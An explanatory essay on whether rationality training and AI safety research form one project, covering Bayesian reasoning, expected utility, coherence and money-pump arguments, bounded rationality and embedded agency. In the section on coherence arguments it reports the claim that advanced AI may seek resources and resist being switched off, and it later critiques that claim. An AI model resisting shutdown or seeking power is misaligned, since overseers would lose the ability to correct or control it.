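# Rationality Training and Advanced AI: Are They One Research Project?

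## The question and its terms

Rationality training is teaching meant to improve how people form beliefs and make decisions. AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially very powerful ones, from doing serious harm. Some researchers hold that both belong to one project, which is to make human minds reason well and machine minds reason well and safely. Others reply that the two fields have different goals, methods and standards of success.

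Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to join the two fields, presents them as separate occupations. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, an AI safety organisation formerly called the Singularity Institute), and on his personal website he introduces himself as "a man who wears more than one hat". He writes about human rationality, by which he means applying probability theory, decision theory and the psychology of cognitive biases (regular errors in human judgement) to ordinary life. He also works on AI that might rewrite itself and so surpass human intelligence. The same person can do both kinds of work without their being one research project, so we need to define the terms of that claim and then examine its parts separately.

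### Rationality, capability and alignment

Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence. Yudkowsky's March 2009 essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* gives the example that if something goes wrong with your eyes or brain, you may believe there is a bookcase against a wall where there is none, and you will be disappointed when you walk over to get a book.

Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. A commuter who wants to be at work by nine, and has good reason to believe the train drivers are on strike, chooses well by taking the bus. This is true even if the union called off the strike overnight and the train would have been quicker. Yudkowsky's wording, "systematically achieving your values", is a little more demanding because it emphasizes results. But because those results must be systematic, one slow bus ride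 doesn't count against the commuter, though a habit of arriving late might.

The two kinds of rationality depend on each other. Clearer Thinking's *What is Rationality?*, an introduction from a website that teaches decision-making, points out that people with mistaken beliefs on important topics often act in ways that take them further from their goals. But the dependence has limits, since a smoker can hold accurate beliefs about tobacco and still smoke against her own wishes.

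Neither kind of rationality is the same as doing well in life. In *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* (July 2023), Raemon, a writer on the discussion site LessWrong, noted that people sometimes succeed by copying their neighbours and working hard. He prefers to reserve the word "rationality" for the study and skill of finding ways of thinking that lead to better beliefs and decisions, and he warned that years of that study may never benefit a given person. A trader objected in the comments that knowing whom to copy, and when, is itself a large part of rationality. Raemon had already granted most of this. The choice that succeeds, given what a person has and knows, may well deserve to be called rational, but that does not show that studying rationality helped anyone make it. A good decision is evidence for rationality training only if the training contributed to it.

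Such training varies widely in length and ambition. The smallest version is a half-hour exercise in which people answer quiz questions, state how sure they are of each answer, and then see how often they were right. The largest are residential workshops lasting several days, such as those of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2012.

"Advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A program would not qualify just by filling in tax returns better than any accountant, but one that could do the jobs of an accountant, a solicitor and an engineer at least as well as they do would come much closer.

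Capability is how well a system achieves the goal it is directed at, and alignment is whether that goal is the one its makers or users intend. Suppose a driver in Bristol types "Newport" into a navigation app, meaning the town on the Isle of Wight, and the app sets a course for the city in Wales. The app may be highly capable, with accurate traffic data and a fast route that avoids roadworks, but it is misaligned because it is taking her to the wrong place. Better traffic data might shorten the trip but wouldn't correct the destination. This is why AI safety researchers treat the two properties separately. People disagree about whether teaching a person to reason resembles adding capability or improving alignment.

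### Two senses of "level"

Anyone who describes the two fields as the same work "at different levels" could mean either of two things.

The first concerns the kind of mind that reasons, which can be a single person, a group or, on this view, a machine. A group can reason badly even when its members reason well. If the nurses on a ward know that a dosage chart contains an error and nobody tells the pharmacist, the hospital acts on a false belief that few of its staff hold. The AI researcher Richard Ngo takes a strong position on levels in this sense in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a running collection of brief posts. He holds that the principles of agency (of having goals and acting on them) are "scale-free", so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can significantly improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa. This is his own "inside view", meaning his personal model of the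 subject, and not an established result.

The second sense comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In his book *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that a full account of any system that processes information has to answer questions at three levels of description:

- What problem does the system solve, and why is that the right problem?
- By what procedure does it solve the problem?
- In what physical material does the procedure run?

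Two friends add up the same restaurant bill. One adds the prices in columns on a napkin, carrying the tens. The other uses a phone, which converts the prices to binary and adds those. The procedures are different, and so are the materials, since one method uses a brain, a pen and a napkin and the other uses a silicon chip. At the level of the problem, however, both do the same thing. They find the sum of the prices, and arithmetic determines the right answer for both.

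The two senses concern different questions, and confusing them makes the single-project view look either obvious or absurd. A person and a machine are different kinds of mind, but they may face the same problem in Marr's sense, such as how far to change a belief when new evidence comes in. Even if they do, they need not solve it by the same procedure, and they certainly do not solve it in the same material.

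The distinction also matters in practice. A rationality instructor works almost entirely on procedure. She can teach a student to write down a forecast before looking at the outcome, but she cannot redesign the student's brain. An AI developer chooses the hardware, the system's design and how it learns. The two could therefore agree completely on what good reasoning is and still have little to tell each other about their daily work. A summary of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, makes a similar point about humans, saying that probability theory and decision theory can express the two kinds of rationality formally but do not fully cover the difficulty of being rational as a human.

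### Three claims in one

"The two are one project" can mean at least three things.

1. They share a theory: the same principles explain what good reasoning is in people and in machines.
2. They share an aim: people in both fields are trying to bring about the same result.
3. They are useful to each other: progress in one speeds up progress in the other.

Evidence for one of these should not count as evidence for the rest. The same is true of work on walking, which includes both a physiotherapist teaching injured patients to walk again and an engineer building walking machines.

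Suppose first that the engineer's machines carry parcels. The same mechanics of balance applies to the patient and the machines, so the physiotherapist and the engineer share a theory. But the physiotherapist wants her patient to live independently, while the engineer wants cheap deliveries, and each could spend a career without using anything the other discovered.

Now suppose that the engineer stops working on legs and builds powered wheelchairs instead. Both professionals now want the patient to get from the bed to the kitchen unaided, but they no longer share a theory. One needs to understand how muscle heals and the other how motors and batteries work, so a better battery does nothing to improve the exercises.

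Finally, suppose the engineer goes back to building a machine for moving parcels, this time one with wheels, and hurts his back. The physiotherapist treats him, and he finishes the machine a month early. Her work has clearly helped his, but the two share no aim or important theory.

The example of the bad back shows how little the claim of usefulness may amount to. Almost any service that keeps researchers healthy, rested or well organised will help their research. The claim supports talk of a single project only if rationality training helps AI safety researchers in some way that a good physiotherapist does not. The usefulness may also run in only one direction. Training people might improve research on AI without anyone learning anything about training people from that research, or the reverse.

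The shared aim needs to be defined just as carefully, because two fields can share a general aim but differ in their specific ones. Rationality instructors and AI safety researchers both want the world to go well, but people in many other fields want this too, so the aim is too general to show that the two are one research project.

### How the link arose

The connection between the two began as a practical one. According to the *Overcoming Bias* page on Yudkowsky's website, he blogged daily about human rationality from August 2007 to May 2009 on *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, and the posts drew around 250,000 page views a month. He then moved them to LessWrong, a new community site, as its initial content. MIRI later published an edited selection of 333 essays from 2006 to 2009 as an e-book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

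Yudkowsky explained his motive in one of those essays, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*. He wrote that many causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, need supporters who are a little more rational than usual, because otherwise people cannot see the case for them. His own institute was an extreme instance. After its work had bogged down for years, he gave up on the direct approach and "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", meaning that he turned to something his original task required. He added that a cause with enormous stakes might struggle to win support because the human brain cannot grasp large stakes.

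Jennifer Kahn told a similar story in the *New York Times* in 2016, in a passage that Issa Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* reproduces. She reported that Yudkowsky found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about the risks of AI and often dismissed them. In 2011 his colleague Anna Salamon volunteered to find a way around the problem, and CFAR grew out of that effort.

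An obvious difficulty with this diagnosis is that it comes from the man whose arguments people were rejecting. Listeners may reject a sound argument because they reason badly, but they may also reject an argument because it is flawed, and neither account includes a test to distinguish the two cases.

Even taken at face value, the account does not show that rationality training and AI research are a single project. Yudkowsky expected that many of the rationalists he "created" would take no interest in AI, and he was content with that. He proposed that advocates of different causes pool their teaching material and agree to keep quiet about the importance of their own cause while teaching. On this view, rationality is a common resource that AI safety uses in the same way as drug-law reform does, and nobody concludes that rationality training and drug-law reform are one research project.

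Yudkowsky later made a stronger statement of unity, but about the large and small problems that human beings face. In the preface of February 2015, he wrote that he had meant the essays to help people solve "big, difficult, important problems", and that he now regretted neglecting everyday life. He insisted that the same laws govern both: "it is all, in the end, one thing." He did not extend this claim to machines in that passage. He also wrote that his largest mistake was failing to see that the hard part of learning this way of thinking was working out how to practise it, more than knowing the theory. If he is right, even a complete theory of reasoning, shared by people and machines, would leave most of a rationality instructor's work still to do.

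Raemon gives a more specific reason for the connection. He writes that rationality and AI alignment are "heavily intertwined" on LessWrong largely because researchers will not be able to watch alignment fail catastrophically and then try again. Scientists ordinarily correct poor reasoning by experiment, but when a failed experiment would be a disaster, they need to rely more on reasoning well beforehand. This is still an argument from usefulness, but drug-law reformers could not use it as easily, because a legislature can repeal a law that turns out badly.

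### Two skills with one name

Raemon assumes that the rationality people learn is the kind that alignment research needs. One commenter on his post doubted that rationality is a single thing, and warned that using one word for several projects that may or may not overlap leads people to overestimate how much they do. Yudkowsky's essays discuss two of these projects "in the same breath": making effective decisions in the real world, and making progress on a question when one has no "traction" on it.

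In the first case the person already has a frame, a settled way of describing the problem. A household deciding whether to insure against floods knows what might happen, what the damage would cost and what the insurer charges. It lacks only good estimates of the probabilities. Once it has those, it can use probability theory and decision theory to decide whether to buy the insurance.

In the second case, the frame is missing. Someone in the early eighteenth century who wondered why iron feels colder than wood in the same room had no clear distinction between heat and temperature. Assigning careful probabilities to the available answers would have helped very little, because those answers confused the two. The commenter describes this sort of work as mostly finding a frame and then revising it. The commenter also distinguishes two further projects that are called rationality: raising the general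 standard of reasoning in society, and evidence-based self-help.

The comment argues without data, but Raemon's post contains a case that fits. He praises *How to Measure Anything*, a book for business people who make decisions with thousands or millions of dollars at stake. It teaches them to update their beliefs on evidence, state their confidence accurately and work out what more information would be worth. Raemon thinks it would not help much with aligning AI, because it does not teach "research taste in novel domains", a sense of which questions and approaches are promising in a field where nobody yet knows.

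He adds that training in research taste would need different feedback from training aimed at success in life. A student who practises stating how confident she is in her answers can check a hundred of them in an afternoon, but a researcher who chooses a way to frame the alignment problem may wait years to learn whether it was a good one. A course could therefore produce excellent calibration scores without anyone knowing how it had affected research taste.

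## The standards of good reasoning that apply to people and machines

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, and Allen Newell, a computer scientist, studied how people solve problems and wrote some of the first AI programs, treating both as one research programme. With the programmer Cliff Shaw they wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of mathematical logic, and in 1958 the three presented its methods as a theory of human problem solving. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them and searched for a step that would reduce it. Someone moving a sofa into a flat does much the same when she sees that it is too wide for the door, decides to unscrew the legs and looks for a screwdriver. Newell and Simon asked students to think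 aloud while solving logic problems, then compared the transcripts with the program's steps.

This was a claim about procedure, the second of Marr's levels. It fails for any machine that solves a problem in a way no person does, such as a phone adding up a restaurant bill in binary. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that some standards of good reasoning apply to anyone who forms beliefs and makes choices, whatever procedure they use, and whether or not those standards explain how real minds work.

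### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

Suppose 1 person in 100 in a town has a disease. A test detects it in 90% of the people who have it, but also gives a positive result for 10% of the people who don't. A resident picked at random tests positive. How likely is she to have the disease?

Bayes' rule, the part of probability theory that covers how evidence should change a belief, gives the answer:

P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(positive)

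The vertical bar means "given". Multiplying the first two terms gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The last term is the chance that a resident, sick or healthy, tests positive, which is 0.009 + (0.1 × 0.99) = 0.108. The answer is 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or 1 in 12. Counting people makes it easier to see why. Of 1,000 residents, 10 have the disease and 9 of those test positive. But 99 of the 990 healthy residents test positive too, so only 9 of the 108 positive results are correct.

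A nurse with a pencil and a hospital's diagnostic software must both get 1 in 12 if they start from these numbers. The calculation is the same for both, but the result depends on what the reasoner knows beforehand. If the woman had symptoms that point to this disease 30% of the time, the same test result would make the disease 79% likely. Two doctors or two machines with different prior information can therefore reach different answers without either making a mistake.

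One argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability imagines a gambler who is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it will stay dry. He will pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost him £1.20 and return exactly £1, so he loses 20p whatever the weather. A betting program with the same beliefs would lose the same amount. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley states the general result that a bookmaker can lock in a profit of this kind if and only if the gambler's degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A companion argument concludes that a bookmaker can do the same to anyone who revises beliefs by a rule other than Bayesian updating.

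### Choices and expected utility

Good beliefs do not settle what to do. A farmer can pick her plums today, when they are worth 60 to her, or wait a week for them to ripen, when they will be worth 100 unless a storm destroys them. "Utility" is the name for this measure of how good an outcome is from the chooser's own point of view. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

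EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

If the chance of a storm is 30%, waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, and she should wait. If the forecast worsens to 50%, the expected utility of waiting falls to 50 and she should start picking.

AI researchers define their subject in almost the same terms. *Rationality as Relevance Realization* (Riedl, 2022) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, where a rational agent chooses the action it expects to do best on its performance measure, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. Riedl reports that Russell and Norvig even consider "computational rationality" a more precise name for the field than "artificial intelligence".

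The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what someone's preferences must be like for expected utility to describe them. Their theorem concerns choices between lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
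- Independence: an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y, if the other half of the gamble is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other probability.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it cannot be outweighed.

An agent's preferences match a ranking by expected utility if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. The question then becomes why anyone should satisfy them.

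The usual answer is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what they could have kept for nothing. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an example. In 1955 a university offers you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. But you prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and you prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean asks for a $20 bribe for each exchange. You pay to become an assistant professor, then an associate professor, then a full professor again. You end up with the job you were first offered but $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

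A candidate who looks ahead could avoid this. She knows that once she holds the associate post, she will pay to return to the full professorship. So she stops at the assistant post, which she prefers to the full professorship, and the dean makes only $20 from an exchange she wanted. Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works against people who look ahead. The dean first offers to confirm the full professorship for a fee. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post, and if she refuses that too, he will let her choose between the assistant post and the full professorship at no charge. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would choose the assistant post at the last stage, so she would take the associate post at the second. She prefers the full professorship to the associate post even after paying the fee, so she pays at once, although she could have kept the professorship for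 free by refusing both offers and then choosing it.

She could still defend her choices by saying that the job she pays for differs from the same job "when I could have had it for free". Gustafsson replies that if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices will count as irrational. He counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Money-pump arguments therefore depend on a judgement about which differences are worth caring about, and mathematics alone does not supply that judgement.

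### What the coherence arguments show

Researchers call arguments of this kind coherence arguments, and they use them differently for people and machines. Philosophers usually conclude that a rational agent ought to satisfy the axioms. In AI safety, as Thornley points out, researchers predict that sufficiently advanced AI will satisfy them. They cite theorems as showing that any agent whose behaviour does not fit expected utility is liable to choose "dominated" strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. Advanced AI will avoid such strategies, they argue, so it will behave as an expected-utility maximiser. Many writers add that such a system is likely to seek resources and resist being switched off.

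Thornley's objection is that no such theorem exists. He went through the results that people cite:

| Result | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences satisfy the four axioms | Preferences match an expected-utility ranking |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences satisfy a related set of axioms | The same, with the agent's probabilities worked out from its preferences |
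| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets on its degrees of belief | Beliefs that break the laws of probability expose it to a sure loss |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms | Beliefs have the structure of probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | Preferences are complete and transitive | Only expected-utility maximisers avoid dominated policies |

The first two have nothing to do with dominated strategies. Dutch books and Cox's theorem concern beliefs only. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness, the axiom that Thornley doubts. The economist Robert Aumann also doubted it, calling it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory, as quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026).

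Completeness can fail even though anyone offered two things has to take one or the other. In Thornley's example, you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. But you may well still have no preference, in which case Thornley says you have a preferential gap.

A dean might try to exploit the gap through a series of trades. Suppose you own the egg and a dollar. You are willing to swap them for the album, since you prefer neither, and then to swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves you a dollar poorer. But your preferences didn't require you to make both trades. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, you would refuse the egg alone and keep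 the album. The policy cannot force you to act against your preferences, as long as your strict preferences are transitive and you know which trades are coming, because you would never make the first trade if you foresaw that every later option was worse than what you had. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a formal version of this argument by Petersen, with a rule of choice that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

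The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem about an agent that, for any two possible worlds, names the price it would pay to move from one to the other. If nobody can exploit the agent for money through a series of trades, its preferences cannot be circular. Shah acknowledged that this set-up assumes completeness, because the agent must name a price for every pair. He came to agree that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition, but he thought the definition odd and the doubt about completeness already familiar. Another commenter on *There Are No Coherence Theorems* compared its title to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because someone could reject their assumptions. These replies are mostly about what deserves to be called a theorem, and they do not show that advanced AI will have complete preferences.

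Other critics attack incomplete preferences directly. John Wentworth had earlier defended them, but *Why Not Subagents?*, which he co-wrote, argues that agents will tend to commit in advance to more complete preferences because they do better that way. For example, two flatmates might each have a veto over any change to their shared pizza order. If one blocks the swap from mushroom to anchovy and the other blocks the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, they are stuck with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni. Both would benefit from agreeing to waive some of these vetoes. Thornley answered that this assumes a rule that considers one trade at a time, whereas an agent that looks ahead can accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, by Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, derives a conflict between many forms of incomplete value and two weak principles.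 One of these is that a lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's.

Gustafsson's book contains what seems to me the deepest disagreement with Thornley, so it is worth stating exactly.

Gustafsson holds that only the options still open should affect whether a choice is rational, but Thornley's collector refuses the egg because of an option that is no longer open. Rational agents can safely keep their preferential gaps only if they may take past options into account. The dispute is harder to settle for people, where the question is what rationality requires, than for machines, where a designer could build in Thornley's policy. That possibility is enough to undermine the prediction that every advanced AI must end up with complete preferences.

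Even complete success would have proved less than it seems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Shah, Richard Ngo and others have noted that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, even the behaviour of an "agent" that does nothing. The function only has to assign the highest utility to whatever the agent does. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) attributes the problem to utility functions that apply to whole histories of action. Expected utility starts to constrain behaviour once someone has specified which outcomes matter.

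People and machines can still share a standard of reasoning if completeness is dropped. The 2026 paper that quotes Aumann shows that, under suitable conditions, a family of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences where a single function cannot. Dropping completeness also has practical consequences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises how developers collect the human judgements they use to align AI, because they generally make people pick one of two answers and do not let them say the two are incomparable. A fully rational person forced to choose in this way can look like someone whose reasoning is limited.

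### Reasoning with limited time and memory

No person or machine can follow these standards exactly. A doctor who considers 30 conditions, each of which a patient may or may not have, faces more than a billion combinations. With 300 conditions, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so a faster computer doesn't help much. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) notes that exact solutions to the problems people supposedly solve often can't feasibly be computed.

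In the mid-1950s, Simon concluded that it can be rational to take the first option that is good enough, because searching for the best one takes effort. He called this satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of someone who must choose among seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. She finds that the second pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, and takes it without looking at the other five.

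People can excuse almost anything as "good enough". AI researchers Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made the idea precise in their 1995 work on bounded optimality, which concerns the choice of a program for a particular machine, whereas earlier theory concerned the choice of an action. A program is bounded-optimal if the machine performs at least as well with it as with any other program it could run. Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run.

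Psychologists then adopted this standard. Lieder (2020) describes using Russell and Subramanian's framework to redefine human rationality as the use of thinking strategies that make the best of the mind's limited resources. Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum had already proposed "computational rationality" in 2015 as a common framework for brains, minds and machines, in which what is rational depends partly on the resources that computing uses. Researchers took a definition written for machines and applied it to people with its mathematics largely intact, which is better evidence for a shared theory than any resemblance between the two fields.

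Lieder and Griffiths write the standard for a single decision as follows, in slightly simplified form:

best strategy = the h in H that maximises E[utility of the result | h] − E[cost of thinking | h]

Here H is the set of strategies that a particular brain or machine can carry out, h is one of them, and E is the expected, or average, value. The cost of thinking includes whatever else the reasoner could have done with the same time and attention. Solving this equation before each decision would itself take a great deal of thinking, but people do not have to do it. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have usually found a good strategy already.

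Under the equation, the best strategy can differ between a person and a computer that face the same choice. Suppose a traveller is looking for a hotel room and a website lists 50. If she compares them all, the room she chooses will on average be worth £40 more to her than one picked at random. If she takes the first that is good enough, she will look at about six and gain £30. Each listing costs her 50p in time and effort, while a program can read all 50 for less than a penny, so comparing them all is the better strategy only for the program.

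| Strategy | Gain from the room | Person's thinking cost | Person's net gain | Program's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all 50 | £40 | £25 | £15 | about £40 |
| Take the first good one | £30 | £3 | £27 | about £30 |

She should satisfice, and the program should compare every room. But programs also need shortcuts when problems get larger. A computer looking for the shortest round trip through 20 towns would have about 60 million billion routes to check, which would take more than 1,900 years at a million routes per second. Faster exact methods exist, but they also become impractical as the number of towns increases.

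A rationality instructor who accepts the formula therefore has to know how much time and effort thinking takes her students, and can't just teach them what the best software does. She also won't always tell them to think harder. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people judged whether more dots were moving left or right and earned points for speed as well as accuracy. People gathered more evidence before deciding than was optimal for balancing the two. Lieder has since used the formula to design tutors for people.

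The formula's status as a standard for people is less clear. Lieder presents it as a redefinition of human rationality, but in the joint article he and Griffiths describe resource rationality as a "methodological device" for building models of the mind, and deny that they designed it as a new standard for judging people. The difference matters for training because an instructor can use a standard of what people should do to see where they fall short, but can't use a model that only predicts what they do for that purpose.

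### Judging a shortcut by its environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to measuring human thinking against an optimum at all. In his account, called ecological rationality, a heuristic (a rule of thumb) is good if it fits the environment in which people use it. Riedl contrasts this with what she calls the axiomatic approach, which is to judge reasoning by its consistency with rules such as those of probability and expected utility.

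A baker who has to predict how many loaves she will sell next Wednesday could use last Wednesday's figure or fit a model with 20 variables to the past month's sales. With so little data, the model will probably fit coincidences as if they were patterns, such as a school party coming in on a rainy day. Last Wednesday's figure may well give the better prediction, even if the model ran instantly and cost nothing. Gigerenzer's case for simple rules therefore doesn't depend on saving effort, which is only part of why they work.

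Defenders of resource rationality reply that the formula already takes the environment into account. The utility of a result depends on the world where the reasoner uses the strategy, so the baker's simple rule can be the more accurate strategy even before the formula deducts anything for the resources used. Lieder and Griffiths also give a version for reasoners with limited knowledge of their surroundings, which averages over the environments that might exist, given what the reasoner has learned from experience and what evolution has built in.

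This answers the charge that the formula ignores the environment, but Gigerenzer has a further complaint. To take an average, someone must list the possible environments and say how likely each is. This is feasible in what decision theorists call a small world, such as a casino, where the outcomes and odds are known. In a large world, such as a new career or a new science, nobody has the list. Riedl thinks that the two schools can be combined and that resource-rational analysis achieves most of this. She argues that the central remaining problem is to work out what is relevant, so that a large world becomes one small enough to reason about. This is the same difficulty as having no frame for a question, and a more powerful computer would have it too.

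### Reasoners inside the world they reason about

The formula also assumes a clear boundary between the reasoner and everything else. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, writing as MIRI researchers, use two characters to explain what is wrong with this assumption. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is playing real life, and she is part of the world she is trying to change.

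Alexei has a good theory. It is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI itself, so the model describes an agent more powerful than anything in the worlds it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", and they find the same separation throughout the leading theories of rational agency. According to them, those theories leave out four facts about Emmy:

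- She has no fixed channels through which all her observations come in and all her actions go out.
- She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store a complete and accurate model of it.
- She can reason about herself and change herself.
- She consists of parts like those of the world around her, and the parts may work against each other.

Even a trivial choice can go wrong as a result. Emmy can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and she cares only about money. She compares the two by asking what would happen if she took each one. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10, the probability that she takes the $5 is zero, and calculating the expected utility of taking the $5 by the ordinary rules of probability means dividing by zero.

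A program that relies on logical proof can fail in a stranger way. Suppose it has access to its own code and takes the $5 if it ever proves that taking the $5 gets it 5 and taking the $10 gets it 0. If it found such a proof, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets 0" would be true, but only because the program would not take the $10, and in logic anything follows from a false supposition. So a proof of the claim would make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim itself. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant say that more learning or thinking does not correct the error, and that adding some uncertainty often fails to help.

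Resource-rational analysis deals with part of this, since its reasoners have limited memory and time. Simon suggested in 1955 that some of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism", and Lieder and Griffiths follow him by counting the mind's limits among the conditions a strategy must adapt to. But their formula compares strategies from the outside, so it doesn't help a reasoner who has to predict her own choice while making it, or who is deciding whether to rewrite the way she thinks.

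People are embedded in the world just as Emmy is, and they take the $10 without difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant ask how real agents manage this, given that nobody can yet formalise the reasoning. A good answer would contribute to the theory of both human and machine reasoning. Other parts of their agenda matter much more for machines than for people. An AI system might read its own source code, run a second copy of itself or build a far more intelligent successor that may not keep its goals, none of which a student on a rationality course can do. Demski and Garrabrant regard the problems these abilities raise as aspects of the same gap in the theory.

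## Whether one simple theory explains all intelligent reasoning

A standard of good reasoning can be complete and still explain very little about how anyone reasons. In chess, the best move is the one that leads to the best result a player can guarantee. That definition applies to a schoolchild, a grandmaster and a computer, but it doesn't explain how any of them finds a move, because there are far too many continuations to check them all. Bayes' rule and bounded optimality have the same limitation, since they define success without specifying a method. If people and machines share a theory in a stronger sense, the methods they use to reach good answers must also have common principles.

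John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, expected such principles to exist. He said that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the engineering project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have argued that human intelligence is like a Swiss army knife, a set of separate tools that each evolved for a particular problem. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) tried to weigh the evidence for the two views. Anna Salamon's efforts from 2011 led to CFAR.

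### The evidence in 2010

Salamon and colleagues asked how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, and how far they are a collection of special-purpose solutions. They specified efficient algorithms because simple, general but hopelessly inefficient ones already exist. One of these, Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, weights each by 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, and predicts what comes next by a weighted vote. With infinite computing power and unlimited data, a method of this kind will predict any source at least as well as any other computable method. The code fits easily in 100 lines of Python, but no real computer could run it in full.

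The No Free Lunch theorems limit what any learner can do with finite data. Suppose every day is either wet or dry, and a forecaster who has seen three days must predict the fourth. Any three days can be followed by either a wet day or a dry one, so any forecasting rule is right in exactly 8 of the 16 possible four-day sequences. "Tomorrow will be like today" does no better than "tomorrow will be the opposite". A rule can beat the others only if some sequences are more likely than others, as they are in real weather. Salamon and colleagues infer that if there is a general intelligence that helps with many tasks, those tasks must have regularities in common. The theorems don't determine how much of human success comes from such widespread regularities and how much from fitting our particular surroundings.

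Evolution provides more direct evidence. If intelligence follows from general principles, evolution should be able to produce a more intelligent animal by adding copies of existing brain structures. If intelligence is a collection of separate tricks, no simple change should help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book would produce the numbers in the second half. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates and cephalopods such as octopuses, which suggests that it evolves fairly easily once animals have a simple nervous system.

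Other evidence is mixed or counts against a single simple theory. The first nervous systems may have required a very unlikely coincidence. People are superb at seeing and finding their way but poor at long mental arithmetic, and they often use their visual imagination to handle abstract ideas. This suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general thinking. Human culture has advanced through both general inventions, such as the scientific method, and particular ones, such as potato farming. By 2010 AI had also progressed through both general methods, such as Bayesian networks, and special ones, such as Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them.

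Salamon and colleagues concluded that the results "weakly suggest" that AI design is relatively intelligible, and they called the evidence extremely preliminary. The argument from brain size is even weaker than they acknowledged. If more of the same tissue makes an animal smarter, the instructions for building a mind may be short, but there may still be no short explanation of how the finished mind reaches its conclusions.

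### How the forecasts turned out

The 2010 paper also drew forecasts from each answer, so the way developers have built AI since then provides a rough test.

| Subject | If intelligence is intelligible | If it is not | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to human-level AI | A conceptual breakthrough | More hardware, or an accumulation of special tricks | General learning methods with far more computing power |
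| Pace | Little warning | Gradual progress | A long series of steadily more capable systems |
| Neuroscience | If it leads the way, brain-inspired AI comes before a full emulation of a brain | Developers copy the brain's shortcuts | Machine learning led the way, with loose inspiration from the brain |
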